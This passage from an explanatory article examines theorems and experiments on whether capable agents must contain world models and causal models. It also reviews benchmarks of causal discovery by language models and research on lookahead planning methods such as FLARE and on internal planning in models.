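Theorem 2 concerns myopic agents, whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its choices don't narrow down any transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

A myopic agent only needs to rank its actions, so its choices need not reveal the probabilities of their outcomes. If pushing opens a door 30% of the time and kicking opens it 20% of the time, the best choice is to push, but the same is true if the figures are 90% and 80%, or 3% and 2%. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value for them. Ranking is still a kind of knowledge, and a myopic agent's choices may well show which action makes an outcome more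 likely.

The contrast supports the claim that long-term planning requires forecasting. An agent can be perfect at immediate goals without getting the probabilities right, but it must get them right to be perfect at deep goals. Success at deep goals is therefore evidence of a world model. Theorem 2 shows that a myopic agent can manage without a world model, but such an agent may still have an excellent one that it uses only to choose its next step.

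### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried out a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. In each state, an action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from records of random actions between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. This is the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the combinations:

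| Maximum goal depth in the test | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals. The average error in the recovered model of the environment fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at 4%. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption of a limited failure rate on every goal. The theorem's guarantee therefore didn't apply to these agents, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average.

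The agents already planned with an explicit model estimated from experience, so the experiment tested whether the procedure could recover an existing model, not whether model-free learners acquire one. The results are consistent with this interpretation. Beyond a depth of 50, deeper goals barely reduced the error, probably because the procedure had by then recovered the agent's own model, including its mistakes. At the greatest depth, twenty times as much experience cut the error about fivefold, close to the 4.5-fold reduction expected from estimating frequencies with that much more data.

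Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, later proved a version of the theorem that needs only a low average failure rate over the test goals. Under this weaker requirement, part of the possible error no longer shrinks as the goals get deeper. With an average failure rate of 4%, the limit on the average error stays above 0.04 at any depth.

### Agents that randomise and agents that cannot see

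Theorem 1 depends on the agent being deterministic. A robot that flips a coin to choose between the red and green buttons succeeds half the time, whatever k is, and this is at least half of the best achievable chance. Its failure rate on these goals is therefore never above 0.5, but its choices give no information about the door.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proved that the result extends to randomising agents as long as d is below 0.5. The error still falls as 1/√n, but the guarantee is looser. For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, it allows an error of about 0.19 at a depth of 51 and 0.08 at a depth of 201, compared with 0.11 and 0.05 for deterministic agents. So the claim that an agent needs an accurate model even if it succeeds only 10% as often as the best agent holds only for agents that never randomise.

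Cifuentes also dropped the assumption that the agent sees the current state. The theorem still holds if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. It holds because the test goals have no deadline. A robot moving at random in complete darkness will sooner or later find the door and push it ten times. The robot only has to press the right button at the start. It doesn't need to know where it is or notice that it has succeeded, because the goals refer to the real state of the world.

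The proof of the original theorem tests whether an agent bets correctly on how often something will happen. It does not test whether the agent can find an efficient route through a series of places, which is closer to what most people mean by planning. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result would also change if goals were defined by what the agent observes, because an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could then be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

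Nayebi proved that an agent that succeeds at goals of this kind, defined by observations, must be able to predict those observations. It must also remember enough of the past to distinguish situations that look the same but call for different bets. Simple yes-or-no bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half, so working out its value takes bets at several odds.

Cifuentes also addressed the objection that the theorem requires success at absurdly complicated goals. The goal "at most 3 openings in 10 pushes", for example, covers 176 different sequences of openings and failures. Cifuentes replaced such goals with a choice between just two sequences, such as the door opening once or staying shut several times in a row. The sticky door has a 0.30 chance of opening once, a 0.34 chance of failing three times in a row, and a 0.24 chance of failing four times in a row. An optimal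 robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. Those two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.276 and 0.318, using goals no deeper than nine sub-goals.

### Agents that know only part of their world

Any realistic agent will be good at some goals and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2025 theorem for assuming a single failure rate for all goals. They studied deterministic agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. They proved that unless such an agent is optimal, it will exceed any given failure rate on some goal if there is no limit on goal depth. Small shortfalls can multiply over many sub-goals, much as prediction errors do over many steps.

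This criticism does not contradict Theorem 1, which fixes the depth in advance. As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem's proof also uses only a small set of goals for each probability. But the criticism makes a single failure rate seem a poor description of a real agent, and it suggests testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time.

Lu and colleagues tested an agent that had incomplete knowledge of a maze with 625 states. They placed a key and a door where the agent had passed their test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by near-optimal routes, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. An agent can therefore complete long tasks even if much of its model is wrong, as long as its route avoids those parts.

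To learn what an unfamiliar agent knows, someone using the test must already have the true probability, or a good estimate of it. The test keeps only the transitions where the agent's choices agree with that value, so the low errors among them are partly a result of the selection. Lu and colleagues also proved that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, someone could construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who sees the behaviour but doesn't know how well it works in the real world could then attribute the wrong beliefs to the agent.

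Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, also proved a more modest claim in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), that a competent agent needs an accurate model only of the actions realistically available to it, such as picking up a block within reach. The result holds even if the agent misses the required standard on some tasks, provided that the chance of a miss on any one task is below 50% and misses on different tasks are independent. The typical error again falls as 1/√n.

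These results make it more plausible that competent real systems must know about their environment, but only about the parts on which their success depends. As Nayebi observes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that are irrelevant to its goals.

### Distance in time and changing environments

Goal depth is a count of sub-goals, so it is a poor measure of how long a goal takes. A sub-goal that the agent must reach "eventually" might take one step or a million. Crossing a continent can be a single sub-goal, while pushing a door 100 times is a goal of depth 201 and might take ten minutes.

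Neither theorem establishes what an agent with one distant goal must know. Theorem 1 guarantees nothing at n = 1, and Theorem 2 covers only goals that must be achieved immediately. Without a deadline, the agent may need no knowledge to reach a single distant state, because wandering at random will eventually get it there. With a deadline, the agent would presumably have to learn which routes are quick, but neither theorem includes deadlines.

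The assumption that the probabilities never change also excludes many ordinary situations, in which prices move, machines wear out and people adapt. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) relaxes it slightly by studying an agent that is in one of several environments without knowing which. Suppose two buildings look identical up to a junction, where the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. If every good route passes through the junction, a near-optimal agent must arrive there with a memory that distinguishes the buildings.

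That memory could be a single fact, which is much less than a model of either building. To show that someone could reconstruct the effects of each action from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues had to assume that the memory also holds enough information to answer a rich set of questions about the next step. Their environments also stay fixed throughout each episode, so the result does not cover a world that changes while the agent carries out its plan.

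### Having a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model. They note that their theorem does not prove that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They also note that their procedure can underestimate an agent's knowledge, because an agent with an excellent model but a poor method of planning will fail at many goals, and its choices may not reveal what the model contains.

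Access to predictions is not enough to make an AI system plan well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes experiments in which models that process both images and text could use a world model as a tool for making predictions. The models generally did worse when they were required to use the tool than when it was optional. In some episodes, GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, never used it, despite instructions to do so before every action. Because the tool was external, these experiments do not test the theorem directly.

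Even a perfect list of transition probabilities leaves some causal questions unanswered. If two features of the environment change together, such as the temperature and pressure in a boiler, the list may not show which affects the other. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal at every goal in their framework without knowing this, whereas an earlier theorem on causal models shows that agents need this knowledge if they must cope with changes to the environment itself.

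## Why planners need causes and not only correlations

Suppose a company has 1,000 customers, half of them loyal, and its sales staff offer discounts mostly to the loyal ones. The discounts have no effect on whether anyone stays. Each year 90% of the loyal customers stay and 50% of the others do, with or without a discount. The company's records look like this:

| Customers | Got a discount | Of those, stayed | Got no discount | Of those, stayed |
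|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal (500) | 400 | 360 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Others (500) | 100 | 50 (50%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 410 (82%) | 500 | 290 (58%) |

Someone who only wants to forecast which customers will stay can use the 24-point gap in the bottom row, because having a discount is a good sign that a customer is loyal. A planner needs to know how many customers would stay if it handed out the discounts itself.

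| | With a discount | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in the records | 82% | 58% | 24 points |
| If the company gives everyone, or no one, a discount | 70% | 70% | 0 |

In the usual notation, P(stay | discount) is 0.82 and P(stay | do(discount)) is 0.70, where "do" marks an intervention.

Suppose a customer who stays brings in $100 and a discount costs $20. A planner that assumes discounts cause the gap in retention values each one at $24. It gives out 1,000 discounts, expecting to gain $4,000, but loses $20,000 because they have no effect on who stays. Planning further ahead makes the discounts look more attractive. Over four years of renewed discounts, the planner multiplies its yearly rates and predicts that 45% of customers will remain with discounts and 11% without, but about 36% remain either way.

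Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help. The errors that Jiang and colleagues studied came from small samples and shrank as the data grew, but here the gap would still be 24 points with a billion customers. The planner has to compare customers within each loyalty group. The rate is 90% among loyal customers and 50% among the others, with or without a discount, and weighting the two groups equally gives the correct 70%. If nobody recorded loyalty, it is a hidden common cause, and the surest remedy is to hand out discounts at random and measure the results. The agents in the experiments on random worlds learned from their own random actions, so their frequencies measured effects. A system that learns from records of what other people chose to do can't assume that its frequencies do the same.

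### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must learn what causes what to cope with a wide enough range of changes to its environment.

The environment is a set of variables, each of which depends on its direct causes with fixed probabilities. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Its utility, a number that measures how well things turned out, depends on the decision and on some of the variables. Someone then changes the environment by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or flipping it, or by choosing at random between several such changes. The agent learns which change has occurred but cannot practise in the changed environment. Its regret is how far its average utility falls short of the best achievable there.

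If an agent has zero regret after every such change, then in almost every environment its decisions are enough to work out the full causal model of everything that affects its utility. That model includes which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, even for variables the agent never observes. If the regret is small, the decisions give an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

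One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment does but cannot experiment on the patients. To judge who is most at risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases cause the symptoms. Knowing which symptoms went with which diseases on the old ward is not enough, because the treatment may have removed a symptom and left the disease.

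### How the proof works

The proof recovers the causal model by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, an agent might earn a point for correctly guessing whether a pump is running or stopped. In the records, the pump is usually stopped when a certain valve is closed. Closing the valve may stop the pump, or the valve may fall shut when the pump stops.

An experimenter tells the agent, "With probability q I will force the valve closed and leave the pump alone. Otherwise I will switch the pump on." The agent then guesses whether the pump is running or stopped. If forcing the valve closed leaves the pump stopped 70% of the time, "stopped" is right with probability 0.7q, so it is the better guess when q is above 5/7, or about 0.71. The experimenter tries different values of q, sees the agent change its guess at about 0.71, and calculates the 70% from that value.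 The probabilities come from a small example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

The experimenter then repeats the procedure with the valve forced open, switching the pump off in the remaining cases. The agent now switches at a q of about 0.56, which implies that the pump is stopped only 10% of the time. Since forcing the valve open changes the probability that the pump is stopped, the valve must affect the pump. If the valve merely fell shut when the pump stopped, both tests would give the same probability. The experimenter can then work back to whatever affects the valve, and so on through every variable upstream of the agent's utility.

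An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. If its regret can be as high as 0.1 points, it may switch anywhere between about 0.64 and 0.79 in the first test, and the estimate widens from 0.7 to a range of 0.64 to 0.78. If opening the valve lowered the true figure only from 0.70 to 0.65, the ranges for the two tests would overlap, and the experimenter might miss the link. This is why weak causal links can go undetected under the theorem for imperfect agents.

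### What the theorem assumes

The phrase "almost every environment" excludes exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but never their average. The theorem also requires that no single policy is best in every environment, because an agent could otherwise follow that policy without knowing anything about its environment.

For planning, a more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility. This fits a doctor who sorts patients by risk or a program that labels images, but it excludes nearly everything an agent would plan for. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their version covers agents that change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves and transforms products, and they show how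 to apply it to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the situation. Their method for recovering the causal model uses an agent that always chooses optimally.

The essay *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, whereas the agent in the theorem is told about them. One of the theorem's authors replied that coping with an unannounced change is harder than coping with an announced one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. The reply seems right.

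The essay's other objection is that the theorem is about behaviour. It shows that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but not that the agent has a separate part that stores and consults such a model. The 2025 theorem about goal-reaching agents has the same limit.

The range of changes is also unrealistic, because no real agent copes with every possible change to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have to know part of the causal model, but they did not prove how much.

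### What the order of events can settle

Causes come before their effects, which makes a planner's job easier. If a company cut its prices in March and its sales rose in April, the rise in sales did not cause the price cut. A model that predicts the next state from the current state and action has this order built in.

However, the order of events doesn't rule out a hidden common cause. In the discount example, the company gave discounts before customers decided whether to stay, and the discounts still had no effect. Nayebi therefore treats the probabilities recovered from an agent as causal only if choosing an action works as an intervention, so that whatever led to the choice does not also influence the result.

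Feedback can hide a real effect. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C by turning up the heating in cold weather, so the heater's output varies widely while the room temperature hardly changes. A planner that relied only on correlations would conclude that the heater does nothing and switch it off to save money.

The order of events also doesn't help identify causes when variables change within the same time step. For example, a company and its rival may both cut prices in the same month, and monthly records won't show which cut came first. More frequent measurements can sometimes separate the two cuts, but a planner often has to use existing records.

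### New goals and changed environments

As long as a boiler keeps working the same way, an agent that knows the burner raises both temperature and pressure can reach any combination of the two that the boiler can produce. It doesn't need to know whether temperature drives pressure or the reverse.

Suppose an engineer now fits a valve that holds the pressure down. If temperature drives pressure, the boiler will get as hot as before, but if pressure drove temperature, it would stay cooler. An agent that has to act well without relearning needs to know which will happen, and the transition probabilities from before the change don't show this. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

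Long plans are more likely to run into such changes because they last longer. If there is a 2% chance at each step that something relevant changes, a 10-step plan has an 18% chance of running into a change and a 100-step plan has an 87% chance. The planner's own actions can also cause changes that remove the correlation the plan relied on. Once the company gives everyone a discount, a discount is no longer a sign of loyalty, and the share of discounted customers who stay drops from 82% to 70%.

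*stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested several learned world models and found that planning success dropped sharply for most of them after even mild changes to the task, including visual ones. These results don't establish that causal knowledge would have helped, because a planner that fails when the background colour changes has a problem with vision.

A planner can use causal knowledge to plan for changes explicitly. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats each change as an intervention on a causal model, and the planner tracks how likely each possible version of the environment is. Alternatively, an agent can notice that its predictions have started to fail, collect new data and relearn. Richens and Everitt's theorem does not apply to an agent that can do this. Relearning works when mistakes do little harm and results arrive quickly, but it works less well when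 the effects of an action appear years later, as they do in many long plans.

### Whether language models can work out causes

Language models learn mostly from text that other people wrote, which contains many statements about causes. A model may therefore answer a causal question by recalling what it has read. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) describes the resulting dispute. Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that models were good at identifying which of two things causes the other. Zečević and colleagues, who called the models "causal parrots", argued in the same year that this was pattern matching. Two early benchmarks from 2023, CLadder and Corr2Cause, could not settle the dispute because they supplied the relevant facts in text and asked questions about them, so the models never had to discover any of those facts themselves.

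Newer tests use invented causal systems that no text describes. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to create a new system for every trial. The model is given measurements of crystals, can change the properties of one crystal, and then has to predict the resonance frequency of another. It also has to identify which properties affect which. The researchers graded the identified links with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses real links or includes false ones.

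With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of trials, but its F1 score was only 0.47. When it could also run experiments, its F1 score rose to 0.80 and its share of correct predictions fell to 80%. The first result, like the discount example, shows that an AI can predict well from observed values while misunderstanding what would happen if it changed them. The second is evidence that GPT-5.2 was not just reciting, because it could not have read about a system that had just been created. Its main weakness was stopping too soon. Failed runs left about half of the permitted experiments unused and ended with explanations that contradicted the model's own data.

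*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models with misleading observations. The model designs a drone using data from 200 test drones, but it sees damage only on those that return. In some scenarios a working antenna attracts enemy fire, so most of the survivors have broken antennas. A model that responds by strengthening the antenna makes the drone easier to find. The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 68% of its final fleet home, while the best possible designs would have saved 78% to 85%. The written reports earned any credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. A poor report doesn't prove that the design was a lucky guess, but the models also tended to move away from good designs they had already found.

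The most recent test, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *ACED* (2026), includes several stronger models released since then. In its main part, the output of an invented greenhouse, hospital ward or data centre has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find a remedy. It can adjust about 25 controls with realistic names, but the program assigns their causal roles at random, so the model cannot rely on recalled knowledge. To pass, it has to recommend a remedy that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, stayed below 4%.

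The researchers also recorded how far each investigation got. These are percentages of cases in each model's first run. A "true lever" is a control that acts on the real cause:

| Model | Tested a true lever by itself | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a remedy that worked | Recommended one | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
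| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The two GPT-6 models nearly always tested a control that mattered, but then often failed to find the right dose or a necessary second control. This was partly a failure of search and partly one of memory, since the models could carry earlier results forward only in their notes or by running code on the stored data. When GPT-6 Astra could see its whole history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%. No model repaired more than 6% of the cases with two independent causes. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a working remedy in 51% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Correlations are therefore a useful source of candidates, provided the planner tests them before relying on them.

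The models did much better in the other part of *ACED*, where the task specifies the causal question or the decision to make. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% of the harder questions right when it could collect data, and 49% of a larger set of similar questions when it could not. Recall and guesswork cannot easily explain so large a difference, so the model must have relied heavily on the data it collected. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90% on the same questions, although it almost never managed a repair. Current models can therefore infer unfamiliar causes, but they are much less reliable when they have to decide what to investigate, as a planner usually does.

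Counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened otherwise, are a separate difficulty. Nayebi proved that even perfect knowledge of what each action does is not generally enough to answer them. Suppose 70% of customers stay when they get a discount, and 70% stay when they don't. The discount may affect nobody, or it may keep some customers and drive away just as many others. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with strong results on reasoning benchmarks are still brittle on counterfactual questions. In a test with driving videos from *Thinking Ahead* (Gong, Fan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 scored about 21 out of 100 on questions such as what would happen if the car turned left, and about 49 overall. Those questions also required the model to judge distances and speeds from video, so the low score does not measure causal reasoning alone.

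None of the systems in *ACED* changes over time, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model finds causes with delayed effects. A planner may not need to discover causes in familiar situations. Many books explain that companies give discounts to customers who would have stayed anyway, and a model that recalls this can avoid the mistake. Recall helps less in a plan that runs for years, because the planner is likely to reach situations that nobody has described.

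## Language models that reason step by step but do not look ahead

A language model may know what an action causes and still choose badly if it doesn't use that knowledge to compare its options. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, but a January 2026 paper introducing FLARE, a planning method for language-model agents, argues that this usually isn't planning. According to the paper, an agent that reasons step by step scores each possible next step by how promising it looks and takes the one with the highest score, while a planner scores each step by what it leads to later.

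The argument depends on how the agent scores each step. If the score perfectly reflected the eventual outcome, the agent would never need to look ahead. Model-free learners try to learn such a score through long practice, but a language model facing a new task is more likely to score a step by how relevant it seems to the goal.

### When the best-looking step is a trap

Suppose an agent has to get a traveller from a village to an island by tonight.

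| First step | How good it looks | What is available next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train to the port | 0.9 | The last ferry has left | Stranded |
| Coach to the port | 0.8 | The last ferry has left | Stranded |
| Bus inland to an airport | 0.2 | An evening flight to the island | Arrives |

The train looks best because it covers most of the distance. An agent that chooses each step by how good it looks will take the train and discover the problem too late to reach the airport.

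Beam search, a common remedy, keeps several partial plans and extends each of them. With room for two plans, it keeps the train and the coach and drops the bus before finding the flight. With room for three, it would keep the bus, but it would drop it again if there were a few more good-looking routes to the port. FLARE's developers proved that this can happen for any fixed number of plans, and that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. Keeping more plans doesn't help if the mistake comes from the score used to rank them.

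Simulating one further step is enough to solve the example. The agent finds no ferry at the port and a flight at the airport, so it takes the bus.

Lookahead can still fail when the important consequence comes just after the last step the planner considers. The FLARE paper constructs tasks in which this happens repeatedly. In a 21-step task with rewards of at most 1 per step, a planner that counts only the next three rewards can finish 5 below the best possible total, and one that counts the next nine can finish 2 below it. These are worst cases, and how often such situations arise in real tasks has to be measured.

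### How FLARE chooses

At each decision, a language model proposes up to eight actions. FLARE simulates sequences that start with these actions, normally 16 of up to three steps each. A language model then compares and scores whole sequences, so a weak first step can get a high score if it leads to a good outcome.

FLARE calculates an action's value as the average score of the sequences that include it. In the travel example, the sequence "bus, then flight" scores well, which raises the value of the bus even though the bus looks unpromising.

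The agent then takes only the first action of the best option before planning again, as in model predictive control. This limits the harm from an inaccurate score.

### What the tests found

The main tests used knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent follows one link from the film to the director and another to the birthplace. The agents always had access to a part of the graph that contained a route to the answer, so missing information could not explain their failures. The developers ran two versions of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o inside two existing agent frameworks. These are the average percentages of correct answers on three sets of questions:

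| Way of choosing | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Beam search, eight plans | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

Simple lookahead accounts for about half of FLARE's gain. In five of six comparisons, the smallest model (8 billion parameters) using FLARE beat GPT-4o choosing the best-looking step. FLARE needs more computation per decision, but the performance of beam search and simple lookahead levelled off well below FLARE's even when they were given more computation.

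The developers also counted how often each method began with a trap, a first step that looked good but had clearly worse prospects than an alternative. The step-by-step method, which chooses the best-looking step, began with a trap 56% of the time, compared with 72% for beam search, 24% for two-step lookahead and 18% for FLARE. The 56% figure is high partly by definition, since only a good-looking step can count as a trap. It is also hard to reconcile with the method's reported accuracy of 60% to 78%. The method reached the right answer only 5% of the time after its first error, so it could have answered at most about 47% of questions correctly. The trap and accuracy figures probably cover different questions or count success differently.

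In ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands, GPT-4o mini completed 61% of tasks when it reasoned step by step and 78% with FLARE. An agent trained with reinforcement learning reached 77% without running a full search before acting. Training can therefore provide some of the benefit of explicit lookahead, at least on tasks that resemble the training tasks.

A model can write out a whole plan in advance without comparing the futures that different steps would lead to, so it may still pick each step just because it looks good. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that planned one step at a time with agents that planned the full sequence first, and found no consistent difference in their accuracy on questions about stored facts.

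### When the simulated futures are wrong

In the knowledge-graph tests, FLARE's simulations were exact, because following a link always leads where the graph shows. Its developers suggest that the method doesn't need accurate long-term prediction, but their tests compared ways of using correct predictions and did not vary how accurate those predictions were.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, did vary it. They took 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, each with four possible actions, and attached a prediction of the immediate result to every action. They then measured how often three open models chose the best one:

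| Prediction attached to each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Success and failure reversed | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |

Every model did better with accurate predictions and worse with false ones, so the models did use the predictions they were given. Their own predictions, however, made no difference. At each decision, one of the four actions was impossible, such as taking an object from a cabinet that the agent had already left. The Llama model predicted that 86% of these impossible actions would work. The two larger models made this mistake far less often, but the impossible actions they recognised were mostly ones they would have avoided anyway. Giving the Llama model Qwen's predictions raised its accuracy by 5 points.

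Over whole tasks, however, even poor predictions helped. Qwen's success rate rose from 81% to 90% when it used its own predictions, about the same as with true results (89%). Yet two-thirds of the objects it expected to find and went looking for were not there. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place raised success to 87%. Much of the benefit therefore came from reminding the agent of things it already knew, so an agent that does better after "imagining" outcomes has not necessarily forecast them well.

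These experiments looked only one step ahead, and language models do worse over longer stretches. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that models were good at identifying the next state of a computer task but got worse quickly when they had to plan a full procedure. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on three simple worlds with fixed rules. In 24 attempts, the models never predicted all 20 steps of a simulation correctly, while programs that encoded the rules did so every time. Planning with an accurate program also produced better results than planning with a language model's faulty predictions.

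Searching more widely through a faulty simulation can raise a plan's predicted payoff without leading to a better choice. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that when a language model had to guess the other players' moves in a multiplayer game, plans looked more successful in its simulation than they were in the real game. Comparing more candidate actions raised the predicted gain but not the actual one. Designers of learned world models also face this problem of overrated plans.

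### Plans inside the model

Language models can prepare for later words without writing a plan down. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model steered the line towards "habit". When they inserted the pattern for a new target word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

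The interventions matter because a researcher can often read a future word from a model's internal activity even if the model never uses that information. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore counts a location in the network as actively planning only if replacing the activity there redirects the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also require the planned word to shape the words before it. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably. In couplets, the models often chose a rhyme early but seldom chose the preceding words to lead to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results, finding internal planning of rhymes and answers in 23 open models.

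All of these plans are short. "Accountant" comes one word after "an", and "rabbit" is one line ahead. FLARE also simulates only a few steps, but the results of those steps depend on an environment. A model writing a poem produces every word itself, so it can choose a rhyme in advance without forecasting anything outside its own text.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for longer plans in models that reason in writing. They trained a small network to predict what a model would write later from the model's internal activity. In one task, the model counts how often a digit appears in a list and reports whether the total is odd or even. The network's accuracy in predicting the final answer stayed near 50%, no better than chance, until the model had counted the last item, and then jumped above 90%. Its top five guesses for an upcoming word or word fragment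 included the correct one more than half the time only for the next two. On easier questions, the network could sometimes detect a rough idea of the answer from the start. A model that can write its plan down has less need to hold one internally, so these results don't rule out planning in the written reasoning.

Some models may have useful foresight without acting on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three open models search for a goal on a small map, where they could see only the neighbouring squares at each step. The researchers trained a simple readout of the models' internal activity to rank the possible moves by the remaining distance to the goal. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the readout identified the best move while the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened less than 2% of the time. In a simulated online shop,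 the readout was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases.

This gap may overstate the models' knowledge. The researchers trained the readout on correct answers, so it could have combined facts that the model had stored separately and never compared. Changing the internal activity in ways associated with better actions raised one model's average shopping score from 0.36 to 0.45, which is better evidence that a model can make poor choices while holding information that would improve them.

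### Whether newer models still do this

FLARE's tests used models from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. *The Tasteful Agent* (September 2026) tested how well two GPT-5.6 models chose between ways of continuing a long task. On average, their accuracy was lower when the consequences of a choice lay further in the future. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest changed accuracy by −0.2 points for one model and +2.2 for the other, even though both reasoned longest about the choices with the most work still to come. The models apparently could identify which choices were hard but could not predict the later work well enough to choose correctly. If so, the main obstacle was forecasting, and telling the models to think harder about the future would not remove it.

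Some agents still take sensible steps that add up to a poor plan. In the bargaining game in *SidConArena* (2026), players do best by investing early in production and turning the proceeds into points later. In a typical failure, an agent saved its resources and made defensible moves each turn, but bought too little productive capacity at the start and had little to convert into points at the end.

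More recent models also fail many long tasks. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of the multi-stage computer tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44%. But a single execution error can make an agent fail such a task, so these scores don't show whether either model considered later steps when choosing early ones.

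## How the accuracy of forecasts falls with distance in time

Forecasts get less accurate with distance in time partly because small errors in the forecaster's knowledge of the present have longer to grow, and partly because more people get a chance to change the outcome. A company's sales next week depend mostly on things that have already happened, while its sales in five years depend on products that rivals haven't designed and laws that legislators haven't debated yet. Forecasters also get less practice at long range. Someone who makes one-week forecasts can check 52 rounds of them in a year, but someone who makes 25-year forecasts may be able to check only one round in a career.

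A planner also has to forecast the results of its own later choices. With five options at each of ten steps, it has nearly ten million sequences to compare. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, treats this rapid growth in combinations as a basic limit on reasoning about the future by both people and AI. Another limit is deep uncertainty, which the forecaster cannot resolve when making the decision.

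### The arithmetic of chaos

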